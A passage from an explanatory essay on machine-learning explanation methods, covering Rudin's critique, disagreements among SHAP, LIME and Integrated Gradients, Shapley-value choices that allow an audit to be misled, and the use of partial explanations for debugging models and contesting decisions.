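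But the argument does not apply to explanations that cover only part of a model's behaviour. "The forest outputs yes for every patient with blocked arteries and chest pain" is simpler than the forest and has no exceptions. It is correct but cannot replace the forest, because it does not cover other patients. "You would have got the loan with an income of 45,000 euros" is also correct but incomplete, and the bank can confirm it by running its model once. Exact Shapley values are correct too, as averages.

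Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the original's behaviour, and by that definition these statements are not explanations. Her other objection, that a correct explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense, does apply to them. She shows a picture of a dog with two maps of the areas a network used, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and the maps look almost the same. The equal Shapley values in the currency example are similarly uninformative.

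### When methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same model differently. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared three methods on four real datasets and found that they frequently contradicted one another. The methods were KernelSHAP; LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case; and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of the model's output along a path to the case. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), practitioners have no reliable way to resolve such disagreements.

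Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces them to how a method fills in the features that are not fixed and how it credits interactions. The currency borrower illustrates the second choice. Replacing one currency with its average value, zero, lowers the score from 1 to 0, so this method gives each currency a full point. Shapley values give each currency half a point, and both results are correct for what the methods measure.

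The first choice, how to fill in missing features, can matter even more. Suppose a bank records each customer's sex and form of address, and the two always match. Its formula uses only sex, scoring women +1 and men −1, and there are equal numbers of each. One common way to compute Shapley values fills in the missing feature from all customers, even if no customer has the resulting combination. For a woman, it gives sex a value of 1 and form of address 0, which matches how the formula works. The other common way uses only customers who share the fixed feature, and gives each feature 0.5. It credits form of address, which the formula never uses, because it measures what can be inferred about the score from each feature.

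This also makes manipulation possible. If the bank replaces sex with form of address in its formula, every real customer gets the same score as before. But the first method now gives sex a value of 0 and form of address a value of 1, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude that sex plays no part in the score. The second method still gives each a value of 0.5.

Other evidence suggests that some methods are poor. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* also cites a benchmark, ROAR, in which many popular methods ranked features no better than chance. In another study, seven methods for highlighting the important parts of chest X-rays all did significantly worse than radiologists. The ROAR result is stronger evidence, because a network may rely on a part of the image that radiologists consider irrelevant, and an accurate highlight would then disagree with them.

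### Debugging a model and contesting a decision

Partial explanations can still be useful. Belle and Papantonis say the people who need them include developers who want to debug a model and consumers affected by its decisions. Suppose a map suggests that a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. The developer can cover the label and run the network again. If the diagnosis changes, the developer has found a fault, even if the map is generally unreliable. Rudin objects that an incomplete explanation may not help, and that developers then have two models to debug instead of one. This is a serious problem when the explanation is a substitute model, but much less so when it is a hint that someone can test in a single run. The greater risk is that a fault never shows up on any map.

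Someone who contests a decision needs an explanation that is correct for their own case. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, which people enter by hand. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one error. With a sufficient reason of five features for a model of that size, the person would know which five entries to check first. If all five are correct, errors in the other 125 cannot have changed the decision. A ranking of features by importance gives no such guarantee. If one of the five is wrong, the person can ask for a rerun with the correct entry, though the decision may still stand for another reason.
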